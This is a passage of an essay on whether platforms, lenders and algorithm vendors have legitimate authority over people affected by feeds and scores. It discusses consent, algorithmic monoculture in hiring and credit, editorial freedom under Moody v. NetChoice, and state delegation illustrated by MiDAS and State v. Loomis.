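Terms of service commonly let the company change the service when it likes and treat continued use as acceptance. Courts put some limits on changes to the terms. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a US appeals court held that a phone company could not bind a customer to new terms that it had merely posted on its website. But terms rarely mention ranking weights, so a platform can usually give comments more weight without changing its terms or giving users a new document to accept or refuse.

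A defender of these systems can reply that people often consent to a procedure without knowing its results. Members of a chess club don't know next year's fixtures, and a magazine's subscribers let the editor choose articles that nobody has written yet. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that nobody can consent to a future rule. But the subscriber sees each issue and can cancel before the next one. A user whose feed changes may not notice, and in an A/B test she normally doesn't know which version she is getting.

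Consent to a procedure also has limits. Kyi and colleagues imagine people who let a platform share their photos with third parties and could not have foreseen that a start-up would want to use the photos to train an image generator. It is doubtful that the old agreement covers the new use. Similarly, someone who joined Facebook to keep up with friends has probably accepted some changes to the order of her friends' posts, but it is much less clear that she has accepted whatever objective the company might adopt later.

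### What it costs to leave

Suppose forty parents arrange lifts to a swimming club through a Facebook group, and all of them would prefer a different app. A parent who leaves alone misses the lifts, so everyone stays. Economists call this a network effect: a service is worth more to each user when more people use it. The parents' staying shows only that each would be worse off leaving alone. In experiments with American college students, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that many active users of TikTok and Instagram would similarly have preferred a world without the apps (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2023).

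Other people can't leave because they have no alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a criminal defendant, who can't choose a court that uses a different risk score. Even where there are several providers, all of them may use automated decisions, or the one that doesn't may be inaccessible, like a school without algorithmic admissions that is too far away to attend.

Whether an alternative is reasonable depends partly on what a person gives up by refusing. A user who keeps a film recommender has plausibly consented to it, because going without one is no great hardship. That reasoning doesn't extend to systems people can refuse only by going without a home loan, a job or medical care. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can, at best, legitimize only low-stakes systems.

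They also point out that people with little money have fewer alternatives, so a consent standard implies that these people are more likely to live under illegitimate power. A bank could use the same score on two applicants and have a right to do so only for the richer one, who could have gone elsewhere. This makes the standard a bad guide for the bank, which could satisfy it by turning away everyone who has no other option. A believer in consent might still accept it as an accurate description of the poorer applicant's situation.

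The idea that people consent to rules by staying is much older than software. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people tacitly consent to a government's laws by enjoying anything in its territory, even if they only travel on its roads. David Hume answered in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a peasant who has no savings and speaks no foreign language isn't free to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule merely by not jumping into the sea.

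Hume's example of a man carried aboard a ship while asleep fits credit scoring better than it fits Facebook. Most people with a credit file never decided to have one, whereas Facebook's users chose to join, even if the platform later changed.

### People who never agreed to anything

Even if every user fully consented to a platform's ranking, they could not consent for people without an account. Lazar observes that promoting or demoting one person's post may matter little to that person, while a platform's decisions about what to amplify can have a decisive effect on public debate. In Poland, one party's staff blamed Facebook's algorithm for more negative campaigning, and voters who had never used Facebook had to live with that campaigning too.

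The distinction between low and high stakes is harder to draw because a feed can matter little to each person who agrees to it but seriously affect people who didn't.

Only some publishers have agreed to Facebook's terms. BuzzFeed had to accept them to run its pages there, and leaving would have meant losing the readers those pages reached. A local newspaper with no page can still lose readers if Facebook shows fewer people the links to its articles that other users post.

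People whom a company scores often have no dealings with it. OQ, the German loan applicant, had gone to a lender, not to SCHUFA. Job applicants may click "accept" before an online test, but the employer has already chosen the test. Data about one person also often comes from someone else. Kyi and colleagues mention people who appear in users' photos without having an account or even being tagged.

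The company can fairly reply that private choices affect strangers all the time. A supermarket on the edge of town may put a grocer out of business, and few people think it needed the grocer's consent. So the lack of consent from third parties doesn't prove that a company wrongs them, but it does mean the company needs some other justification for its power over them, such as a right to run its own business as it sees fit.

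### When every lender uses the same score

A borrower who dislikes one bank's cutoff can normally try another, so competition seems to make consent more plausible. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) explains how this can fail.

Creel and Hellman concede that companies may often make arbitrary decisions. They think a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces wrongs nobody, however silly the policy, because employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. They make exceptions for cases such as racial discrimination or a broken promise about the criteria. An applicant without purple shoelaces can still apply to employers with different criteria.

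A model can learn an equally silly criterion. If the few Williams College graduates in its training data all happened to default, it may score everyone who went there lower. This is a nuisance to Williams graduates if one lender uses the model, but if every lender does, reliable borrowers from Williams can't get a loan anywhere. For Creel and Hellman, this is a moral problem because of the range of opportunities that people lose. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and a criterion that doesn't even serve the lender's interests can't provide one.

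Suppose a million people each apply to ten lenders, and each lender rejects 30% of them. If the lenders decide independently, all ten will reject about six people on average (0.3^10 is roughly 6 in a million). If they all use the same score and threshold, they will all reject the same 300,000 people.

Complete independence is unrealistic, though, because lenders look at the same debts and incomes, and some applicants really are bad risks. Suppose instead that 200,000 of the million would default and that every lender spots them. Each lender also wrongly rejects one in eight of the other 800,000, independently of the other lenders.

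| How the ten lenders decide | People each lender rejects | People all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| Completely independent decisions | 300,000 | About 6 |
| Same 200,000 bad risks, independent mistakes about the rest | 300,000 | About 200,000 |
| One score and one threshold | 300,000 | 300,000 |

If the shared score is as accurate as each lender's own judgement, moving from the middle row to the last shuts out another 100,000 people, all of whom would have repaid. Having ten lenders to apply to doesn't help them, because all ten use the same score.

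Breaking up a dominant vendor may not be enough to prevent this. Creel and Hellman note that rival firms often train their models on the same few datasets and can inherit the same mistakes. Still, using different models seems to help. *Picking on the Same Person* and later work use the term "systemic exclusion" for cases where every employer screens out the same applicant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates this with firms that use language models to choose whom to interview. Exclusion was somewhat higher when the firms all picked models from one company than when they picked at random, but this difference was fairly small compared with the effect of all using the same model.

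### The same people, rejected everywhere

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used one vendor, pymetrics, which had applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Pymetrics usually trained a model for each employer on the game results of at least 50 of that employer's current employees. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and the researchers think employers were very likely to reject those applicants.

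Ten percent of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for that and still found more people rejected by every position they applied to than chance would explain.

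Part of the reason is that the vendor kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications, so a poor result in January could still count against someone in November. In addition, 42 models screened applicants for more than one company, so someone who applied to a second employer might be assessed by the same model again without realizing it.

Applying more widely would have helped. The researchers had the vendor run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and all 939 people with usable results were recommended by at least 52 of them. Nobody applies for 495 jobs, though, and in a simulation of a more realistic search, applicants had to try 25 models to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

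These results don't show how many of the rejections were mistakes. The researchers had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, and weak candidates would fail repeatedly even if ten unconnected managers judged them. Rejections looked independent in the comparison study, an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to large American firms. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons why several employers might reject the same person.

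*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper on the same problem, accepts that rejection everywhere isn't always a wrong, since some people will end up without a job if there are more candidates than jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, develop this into the strongest reply to Creel and Hellman. With a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm leaves as many people unemployed as different algorithms would. One rejection also doesn't have to mean rejection everywhere, because once the first firm hires its top-ranked candidate, the runner-up heads the list at the next.

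The reply works less well for credit. Hedden and Raghavan agree that with a fixed score threshold, more people succeed when firms use different algorithms, but they explain that this is because the example implicitly adds jobs. A model of the labour market shouldn't assume extra jobs, but lenders often can make more loans. If lenders have the money, the extra 100,000 borrowers in the table could get loans without taking anyone else's.

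Even for jobs, the reply is about how many people lose out, whereas the consent argument depends on whether a particular person can go elsewhere. An applicant who thinks the games are a bad test of her ability can't escape them by applying to another of the vendor's clients, and it doesn't help her that somebody else got the job. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that competition may bring back some variety, because an employer that looks at different information can hire good people whom its rivals overlook, but until that happens, applying elsewhere is unlikely to help her.

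### Turning profiling off

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act is meant to give users a real choice without making them leave the platform. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling (roughly, using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests).

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over how Facebook and Instagram provided this option. Users who chose the unprofiled feed were returned to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another section, so they had to refuse profiling repeatedly. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice permanent and easy to find for Dutch users. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, quotes the court's view that having to choose again and again "leads to choice fatigue".

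Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though about 4% of users waited longer. In March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days at €100,000 a day. The company has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court and plans to contest in full proceedings whether it broke the law.

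EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, published a complaint that YouTube makes its option without profiling counter-intuitive and hard to reach. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities, says platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards profiling.

A permanent, visible switch makes it more reasonable to say that users who leave profiling on have accepted it. But Meta still designs both feeds. According to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, users who chose the feed without profiling lost direct access to features such as direct messages. Anderson's point that choosing from a set of options doesn't justify the set applies here too.

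Nobody seems to know how many people will use the switch. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for contractors to help it measure how often people use such controls. Article 38 doesn't help job applicants, borrowers or users of smaller platforms. The court's orders don't cover Facebook users in Belgium. A publisher that loses readers under the profiled feed can't switch it off for them.

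### Feeds that users choose for themselves

Some services go further, such as the social network Bluesky, which lets outside developers build feeds and lets users switch between them without losing their contacts. That removes much of the network effect, because the swimming club's parents could each change their ranking and still arrange lifts in the same place. Outsiders can sometimes re-rank feeds without the platform's help, as Piccardi and colleagues did with their browser extension for X.

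In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) tested a film recommender that let people choose its objective. For 53 days, 22 participants could switch between a personalised ranking and one that mixed in more genres. They changed their settings 248 times and clicked on 65% of the personalised recommendations and 62% of the diverse ones. The three-point gap could easily be chance, given that there were 1,867 recommendations in all. The number of changes is more interesting, though people who volunteer to test adjustable settings are probably keener on them than most.

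Letting users choose their feed leaves out people who never open the menu, because whoever sets the default still decides for them. It also leaves out everyone affected by what other people choose. If most users pick a feed full of insults, politicians have the same reason to supply insults as before, even though one company no longer makes the choice.

Borrowers have no real choice of credit-scoring formula. A borrower who could choose would pick whichever formula made her look safest, and lenders would stop trusting it. When American regulators allowed a choice of mortgage credit score, they gave that choice to lenders.

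### Consent by assembly

Kyi and colleagues propose replacing individual consent, at least in some cases, with "consent assemblies" that decide for everyone affected. The model is the citizens' assembly, which usually has 30 to 200 members. A regulator or a company would ask for permission to use data for some purpose. Organisers would draw a panel by lottery and balance it to resemble the population, including people who don't use the service. The panel would hear from the company and from independent experts, discuss the request, and accept it, reject it or attach conditions. Recommendations would need the support of at least 75% of members, and a new panel would meet if the technology or the law changed.

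Assemblies address several of the difficulties because members would have time to understand the question, non-users would have a voice, and a new use of old data would need a new decision. Kyi and colleagues designed them for data collection, but an assembly could also consider whether a feed should reward comments or where a lender should set its threshold.

The assemblies are still only a proposal, which Kyi and colleagues illustrate with invented cases. Companies and regulators could decline to follow an assembly's recommendation if they explained why. The assemblies might also take away the "reject all" button, which people who already know they want to refuse tracking might reasonably want to keep. Kyi and colleagues suggest to businesses that a default set by an assembly could be more profitable than the present system, in which many users refuse all tracking.

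An assembly does not secure the consent of people who disagree with its recommendation. On a panel of 100, a recommendation could go ahead on behalf of millions of people outside the panel even if as many as 25 members objected. Kyi and colleagues suggest separate panels for groups with particular concerns, such as people who rely on accessibility features, but those groups will have dissenters too. An applicant whose score falls below a threshold that the panel approved may have been better represented than OQ was, but she still hasn't consented to the threshold. The panel's right to decide for her would therefore have to come from the fairness of the procedure.

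## Editorial freedom and ownership as grounds for deciding alone

A bookshop owner decides which books go on the front table. Writers whose books stay in the storeroom may lose sales, and customers weren't consulted about the display, but hardly anyone thinks the owner needed their permission. Companies can make the same argument about feeds and scores. If they are right, it matters much less that OQ never agreed to SCHUFA's formula or that BuzzFeed disliked Facebook's ranking weights, because neither was entitled to a say.

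### The case for deciding alone

The simplest argument is ownership. A platform writes its own software and pays for its servers, and a lender risks its own money. Whoever bears the losses has a good claim to make the decision. In the earlier loan example, raising the threshold to 15% could cost the lender $48,000, so applicants who voted for it would be spending the lender's money.

Another argument is that ranking is a form of editing. Only a few posts can appear near the top of a feed, so someone has to judge which ones deserve attention. Even a newest-first feed favours people who post constantly. Having many editors who disagree is also healthier than having one body decide for everyone, and if companies lose this power, the government may well gain it.

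Companies that fight spam and fraud also need to act fast. A spammer who finds a gap in a filter can send millions of messages in a morning. A company that had to announce every change and wait for comments would leave the gap open and tell the spammer how it planned to close it.

### Moody v. NetChoice

In the United States, the editorial argument has constitutional support. The leading case, the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), concerned 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove, demote or label users' posts. The Texas law barred platforms from doing so because of a post's viewpoint, and its main sponsor accused "West Coast oligarchs" of silencing conservatives. Trade groups for the platforms challenged both laws under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction.

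The court did not strike down either law. The trade groups had challenged the laws as a whole, so they had to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the lawful ones. The lower courts had barely looked beyond the biggest feeds to services such as direct messaging, so the justices sent both cases back. The technology writer Mike Masnick reports in *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) that the Florida case is now going to trial.

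Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained why Texas would probably lose over Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. In 1974 the Supreme Court had ruled that Florida could not make the Miami Herald print a reply from a candidate it had criticised. In 1995 it ruled that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade include a gay and lesbian group. Kagan reasoned that platforms, like the newspaper and the parade organisers, combine other people's speech into something of their own when they apply their written standards to posts. Accepting nearly everything did not weaken the platforms' case, she wrote, because the parade organisers had been lenient too. She added that a state may not change the mix of private speech just because it prefers a different one.

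Three justices agreed only with the outcome. One of them, Samuel Alito, called this part of the opinion nonbinding.

### Feeds that respond only to the user

Kagan left out of the analysis feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without applying any independent standards. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024), written for the privacy group EPIC, concluded that platforms would struggle to get protection for any curation that doesn't enforce their own guidelines.

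A California law soon tested this by barring platforms from giving personalised feeds to users they know are minors, unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block that part of the law. Judge Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, described a spectrum on which an algorithm that carries out human editorial directions is more likely to count as speech, while one that only gives users what they seem to want probably doesn't. The companies would have to show where their own feeds fell on that spectrum.

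The same court did block California's rule against showing minors how many likes a post had, because a like count conveys a particular message. For now, though, the state may stop a platform from using a teenager's history to predict what she will like.

Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases. On 5 August 2026, Judge Davila (2026) refused to block the feed rules in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. The companies had argued that their feeds tell users, roughly, "we think this will interest you". Davila answered that a model predicts what will interest each user from their history, so the companies don't decide what is interesting and the feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. Recommending cat videos doesn't express a company's belief that cats are good, whereas banning hate speech expresses a moral judgment. The companies pointed out that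 people had chosen to maximise engagement, but Davila did not think they had shown that setting this objective was itself expressive.

Masnick replies in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) that a judgment about what readers want is still an opinion, and that editors make such judgments all the time. Davila's order is preliminary, and the companies have appealed. In September they urged the appeals court to block enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

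### A mirror with settings

A company can reorder a feed by changing the weight it gives to comments, even if the user's behaviour stays the same, so I think a mirror is a poor comparison for a feed. Facebook changed its users' feeds in January 2018 even though they had not all developed new interests. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users did not prefer the political posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for them.

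Davila's legal conclusion could still be right. A choice can affect many people without expressing anything, as when a city decides how long a traffic light stays red. If setting a comment weight is similar, the state has more freedom to regulate it, but the company still has just as much power over users.

If Masnick is right instead, a company that defends its weights as editorial judgment can't also say that it merely gives people what they ask for. Zuckerberg's 2018 announcement, which favoured interacting with friends over passively watching videos, sounds a lot like an editor's view of what is good for readers.

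### Speech and liability

Claiming a feed as its own speech can also expose a platform to lawsuits. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, shields online services from most lawsuits over content that other people provide. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl after TikTok recommended a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court reasoned that if curating a feed is the platform's own expression, as the Supreme Court had just said, then so is recommending a video, and Section 230 doesn't protect a platform's own speech. Another appeals court rejected a similar argument against Facebook in 2025.

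The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a trade-off in which recommendations that lose Section 230 protection because they are the platform's own content should gain First Amendment protection. Davila's order casts doubt on this, since a feed might end up with neither protection. The appeals court that covers California has not settled the matter. In August 2026, it let about 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction proceed without ruling on Section 230, as Stanciuc reported in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026).

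### Are scores opinions?

Companies have also defended scores and ratings as speech. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a suit against Google by Search King, an advertising business, over a cut in its PageRank, Google's measure of a website's importance. The court held that a PageRank was an opinion and that nobody could prove it false. In 1999 another court had protected a negative assessment of a Colorado school district's bonds by Moody's, the credit rating agency.

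Google and Moody's had published those assessments to the public, but a confidential report about one borrower gets less protection. Dun & Bradstreet once wrongly told five subscribers that a Vermont builder had filed for bankruptcy. In 1985 the Supreme Court let the builder collect damages, and the lead opinion stressed that the report was of purely private concern.

A threshold is even harder to defend as an opinion. A lender may believe that an applicant is a bad risk, but refusing her a loan is an action, not just a statement about her. American law forbids lenders to reject people because of their race or sex, and a lender couldn't avoid that law by calling the rejection an opinion. The editorial argument therefore does little to justify most scoring systems, and their owners have to rely on ownership instead.

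### What a right against the state leaves open

Even where the First Amendment protects a ranking, it does so only against the government. The parade organisers had a right to exclude the gay and lesbian group, but people who accept that ruling can still think the organisers behaved badly. Similarly, a platform can have a legal right to choose its weights without moral authority over the people those weights affect.

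The legal right also varies by country. A Dutch court ordered Meta to let users turn off profiling permanently, while a similar order in the United States would face a First Amendment challenge. If the constitutional right were enough to give Meta moral authority over its feed, Meta would have that authority in the United States but not in the Netherlands.

The reasons for a right to editorial freedom carry moral weight. A government that controlled ranking weights could make its critics hard to find, and Texas openly wanted to change the mix of political speech. This is a strong reason not to let a government choose the weights, but a much weaker reason to let a company choose them without consulting anyone.

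### Newspapers and telephone lines

Pat Tornillo, the candidate in the 1974 case, objected to what the Miami Herald had printed about him. The Herald did not control whether his supporters could hear from him by letter, by phone or at a meeting. A feed helps determine which of a candidate's followers see the candidate's posts, and whether a grandmother's photos reach her family. Lazar distinguishes passive conduits from intermediaries that monitor people's dealings and intervene in them in real time, which a newspaper can't do.

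Few people would let a phone company choose whose calls go through first, even though it owns its network. That comparison is also imperfect, because a phone company can connect nearly every call, whereas a platform has to put something at the top of a feed. The Supreme Court said that although individual posts may come from other people, "the larger offering is the platform's". This is fairly convincing for a feed of strangers' videos, which the platform has brought together, but less so for posts from friends the user chose to follow.

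Newspapers are also easier to criticise than personalised feeds. Everyone who buys the Herald sees the same front page, so readers can argue about it together. Two people with personalised feeds may not know what the other has seen.

### Where an owner's domain ends

Lazar accepts that people may decide as they like within a domain that is properly theirs. The ownership argument assumes that a feed or a loan book is such a domain, but ownership alone has never determined how much control an owner has. An American restaurant owner can't turn customers away because of their race. In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not punish a woman for handing out religious leaflets in a town owned entirely by a shipbuilding company. In 1980 it let California require a shopping centre to admit students collecting signatures for a petition. In *Moody* the court explained that the shopping centre's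 owner, unlike a newspaper, had not claimed to be expressing anything.

American courts have declined to treat platforms like company towns. Still, the company-town cases suggest a sensible moral limit on ownership, which is that owners should have less say over their property as more of other people's dealings with each other come to depend on it.

Keeping the threshold at 10% saves the lender money, but 132 people who would have repaid go without loans. This doesn't oblige the lender to make loans at a loss, but owning the money and bearing the losses aren't enough to entitle it to set the threshold alone.

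### Public-interest rules that pay

Some private rules affect people and businesses well beyond a company's own customers and still benefit those customers. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022.

*When Serving the Public Interest Generates Private Gains*, by the political scientists Beaumier and Newman, uses Apple's policy to examine why companies make such rules. A platform often connects two groups, such as phone users and advertisers. By protecting users' privacy, it can make information about them scarcer, so that advertisers pay more for it and depend more on the platform. In 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the policy. It found Apple's methods neither necessary nor proportionate, though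 it did not object to the policy's aim.

A profitable rule can still be good, and iPhone users may well be better off with this one. But if companies protect the public when it is profitable, we should expect less protection when it isn't. Zuckerberg's reluctance to accept less engagement in order to reduce false material is an example.

### What speed can justify

A bank that suspects a card is stolen has to block the payment within seconds. It can then text the customer and release the payment if she confirms it. The need for speed justifies acting first and keeping some details of the filter secret, but it doesn't excuse the bank from explaining itself or correcting mistakes afterwards. Public agencies can also skip the usual procedure in an emergency, as Arkansas did.

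Most changes to an objective are not emergencies. Facebook's 2018 points system shaped its feed for years, which left plenty of time to consult people. Deciding alone also doesn't guarantee speed. After Facebook changed how it ranked civic and health posts, it took more than a year to announce wider tests of a similar change for political posts. X has published many of its weights, which suggests that a platform can fight spam without keeping its whole formula secret.

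### Where the defence works

The owner of a small chess forum can use all three arguments, because they own the site, have an obvious view about what belongs there, and need to remove spam quickly. A shop that ranks its own kettles and a newsletter that picks articles also have good claims to decide alone. So does a small bank that sets a threshold for lending its own money, as long as applicants can go elsewhere and the bank obeys discrimination law.

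The defence works well for a dominant social network's spam filter and its refusal to carry hate speech, but much less well for the weights that determine how billions of people reach one another.

A firm like SCHUFA has a weaker case for deciding alone. It owns its formula, but the money at risk belongs to the lenders. It gives its opinion of a borrower to those lenders, not the public. A credit formula also rarely has to change overnight.

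## Delegation from the state to vendors and platforms

A company that can't rely on ownership or editorial freedom may still claim the right to decide because a public body gave it the job. Governments buy risk scores for courts and fraud detectors for benefits offices, and they require platforms to remove illegal material. In both cases, a company exercises part of a power that belonged to the state. Lawyers and philosophers call this transfer delegation, and they have ideas about when it is acceptable. Those ideas don't fit Facebook's ranking weights as well, because Facebook did not get its power over the feed from a government.

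### Why legislatures delegate

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, but a few hundred legislators can't write safety standards for every drug, railway and power station. As Calo and Citron describe it, the usual defence of delegating this work is that agencies can build expertise in one subject, fit policy to particular circumstances and change it when conditions change.

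When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy to pursue and boundaries to stay within. The test is lenient. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the Supreme Court has found a delegation invalid on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Agencies must also generally take comments on new rules and explain them, and courts can overturn arbitrary decisions. Critics still complain that delegation lets members of Congress take credit for popular decisions and blame officials for the rest.

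Expertise and flexibility are reasons to give an agency power. Legal limits, a duty to explain its decisions and court review are supposed to keep the agency answerable once it has that power.

### Officials who can't explain their software

Calo and Citron argue that agencies often throw away their expertise and flexibility when they automate. One of their examples is MiDAS, a fraud detection system that Michigan's unemployment agency built with a vendor for about $45 million and launched in October 2013. One of its formulas spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no income for week ten. The formula assigns her $500 for that week, so the system treats her report as fraud.

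Within two years, the state had used MiDAS to accuse at least 34,000 people of fraud. It charged penalties of 400% and took money from wages and tax refunds, although many of the accused never checked the web portal where the accusations appeared. In 2017 the agency finished reviewing the fraud cases and reversed 64% of them.

Anyone familiar with unemployment insurance could have spotted the fault in the formula, because people often lose their jobs partway through a quarter. Officials elsewhere couldn't check their systems either. In the Arkansas home-care litigation, the algorithm's designer found a mistake in one patient's case only when her lawyer asked him to work through it in court. Calo and Citron conclude that officials who can't understand, explain or adjust their software no longer have the qualities that justified giving them power.

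Calo and Citron point out that a human contractor can know the subject, use judgment and give reasons, so this argument does not apply to contractors in general. An agency does not avoid the problem by writing its own software, either. Idaho's health department built a tool to set care budgets for disabled people, and a court found that more than 18% of the records behind it contained incomplete or unbelievable information.

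Calo and Citron acknowledge that their examples come from lawsuits and so may be unusually bad. They blame underfunding for much of the trouble and would let agencies keep using software where it adds to their expertise.

### Buying software as making policy

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) focuses on how agencies acquire these systems. Purchasing law is meant to promote goals such as good prices and fair competition between bidders, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. The federal requirement to take public comments exempts matters relating to contracts. An agency that wrote a new fraud standard into a regulation might have to publish it and answer objections, but it can buy software containing the same standard without doing either.

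Mulligan and Bamberger say that agencies usually have no say in how a purchased system trades false positives against false negatives, or where it sets its thresholds. They cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records about six algorithmic programmes from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most agencies had no record even of what problem the model was supposed to solve, though an agency may know more than it discloses.

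Some of the policy in a model is hard to recognise as policy. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocers who served East African Muslims from accepting food stamps, because its software had flagged large purchases made minutes apart, often for round dollar amounts, as suspicious. These patterns had innocent explanations. Women often shopped in groups of two or three, families without transport bought a lot in each trip, and people ordered meat by the dollar rather than the pound. Someone had chosen to judge every shop by one model of normal buying, and that choice excluded these grocers from the programme.

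It is unclear how often agencies buy such systems instead of building them. A 2020 review that Calo and Citron cite found that federal agencies had built 53% of the AI applications it examined in-house. But *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes Senator Gary Peters as saying in 2023 that agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. It adds that experts expect the share to be higher in state and local government, where fewer people have the skills to build AI. Purchasing rules may also miss some systems. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* asks how local governments can review AI proposals that bypass the usual bidding process.

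### State v. Loomis

The best-known American dispute over a vendor's score began in Wisconsin, where courts used COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in 2013 to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using a secret formula violated his right to due process, and that the formula improperly included his sex as a factor.

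The state said that COMPAS compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same sex, which can change the offender's risk level. COMPAS reports risk on a scale of one to ten, and Northpointe's guide calls scores from eight to ten high. Suppose a man and a woman have the same raw score, which falls in the sixth decile for men and the eighth for women. He would score six, which is medium risk, while she would score eight and be considered high risk. There may be good reasons to compare women only with women, but a legislature would probably want to debate them.

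Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin's government had ever discussed the matter, and they infer that it left the decision to Northpointe. The state also had not tested COMPAS on its own population, although a report had stressed the need to do so.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to warn judges that the formula was secret, that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin, and that some research had raised concerns about how it classified minority offenders. Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The federal government's lawyer conceded that the use of sex in such scores was "a serious constitutional question", but advised against taking the case because it was unclear how COMPAS took sex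 into account. The US Supreme Court declined to hear it.

A judge who reads the warnings knows to be careful but not which way the score might be wrong. For example, knowing that a score is untested in Wisconsin doesn't help the judge decide whether to treat an eight as a six or a ten. The Wisconsin ruling limited what judges could do with Northpointe's choices, but it didn't require any public body to make those choices itself.

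Lazar points out that Northpointe's chief executive can influence decisions in many jurisdictions at once, for example by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Previously, nobody could do that without going through legislatures and courts. Judges can still disregard Northpointe's scores, so this power is less complete than a legislature's, but it is much easier to use unnoticed.

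### Can officials keep control by setting the objective?

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that agencies can lawfully rely on machine learning. They reason that someone has to give a learning algorithm a mathematically precise objective, so there will always be an intelligible principle behind its results. They add that an algorithm has no interests of its own, unlike a private business, which might use public power for profit.

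Coglianese has also compared algorithms to thermometers. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm doesn't have to explain how the thermometer works, only show that it is accurate. Similarly, an agency could explain what its algorithm is for and show that it performs at least as well as the previous method. Automation may even make government more accountable, because a program applies a policy consistently, while thousands of officials can depart from it in different ways.

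Calo and Citron doubt that a mathematical objective resembles the kind of principle Congress gives to officials. They also think Coglianese and Lehr apply the legal test for delegation without asking why courts accept delegation. If courts accept it because agencies are experts, an agency can pass the test and still lack the expertise that the test assumes.

The thermometer comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Coglianese wants. A regulation sets the temperature above which food is unsafe, and the thermometer only measures the food's temperature. Northpointe supplied the measurement and also decided what counted as a high score. COMPAS has no interests, but Northpointe does, including keeping its formula secret. Coglianese's argument works well where officials choose the objective and the threshold themselves and test the results, which Wisconsin had not done.

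### Expertise and the right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt object to Calo and Citron's argument because they don't think expertise can entitle anyone to power. If lack of expertise were the only problem, an agency could become legitimate by training its staff in statistics.

Calo and Citron partly explain how expertise justifies delegation. For them, the right to run unemployment insurance comes from an elected legislature, not from knowing a lot about the program, and the legislature may share that right with an agency because the agency has expertise. On this view, expertise is a condition of the delegation, and an agency that loses its expertise violates that condition.

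But the criticism is right about vendors. Suppose Northpointe employed the world's best criminologists and its scores were excellent. The argument from expertise would then give us no reason to object to the company setting sentencing policy, and might even support it. To explain why that would still be wrong, we need an account of who has the right to set the policy.

### From Carter Coal to a telephone fund

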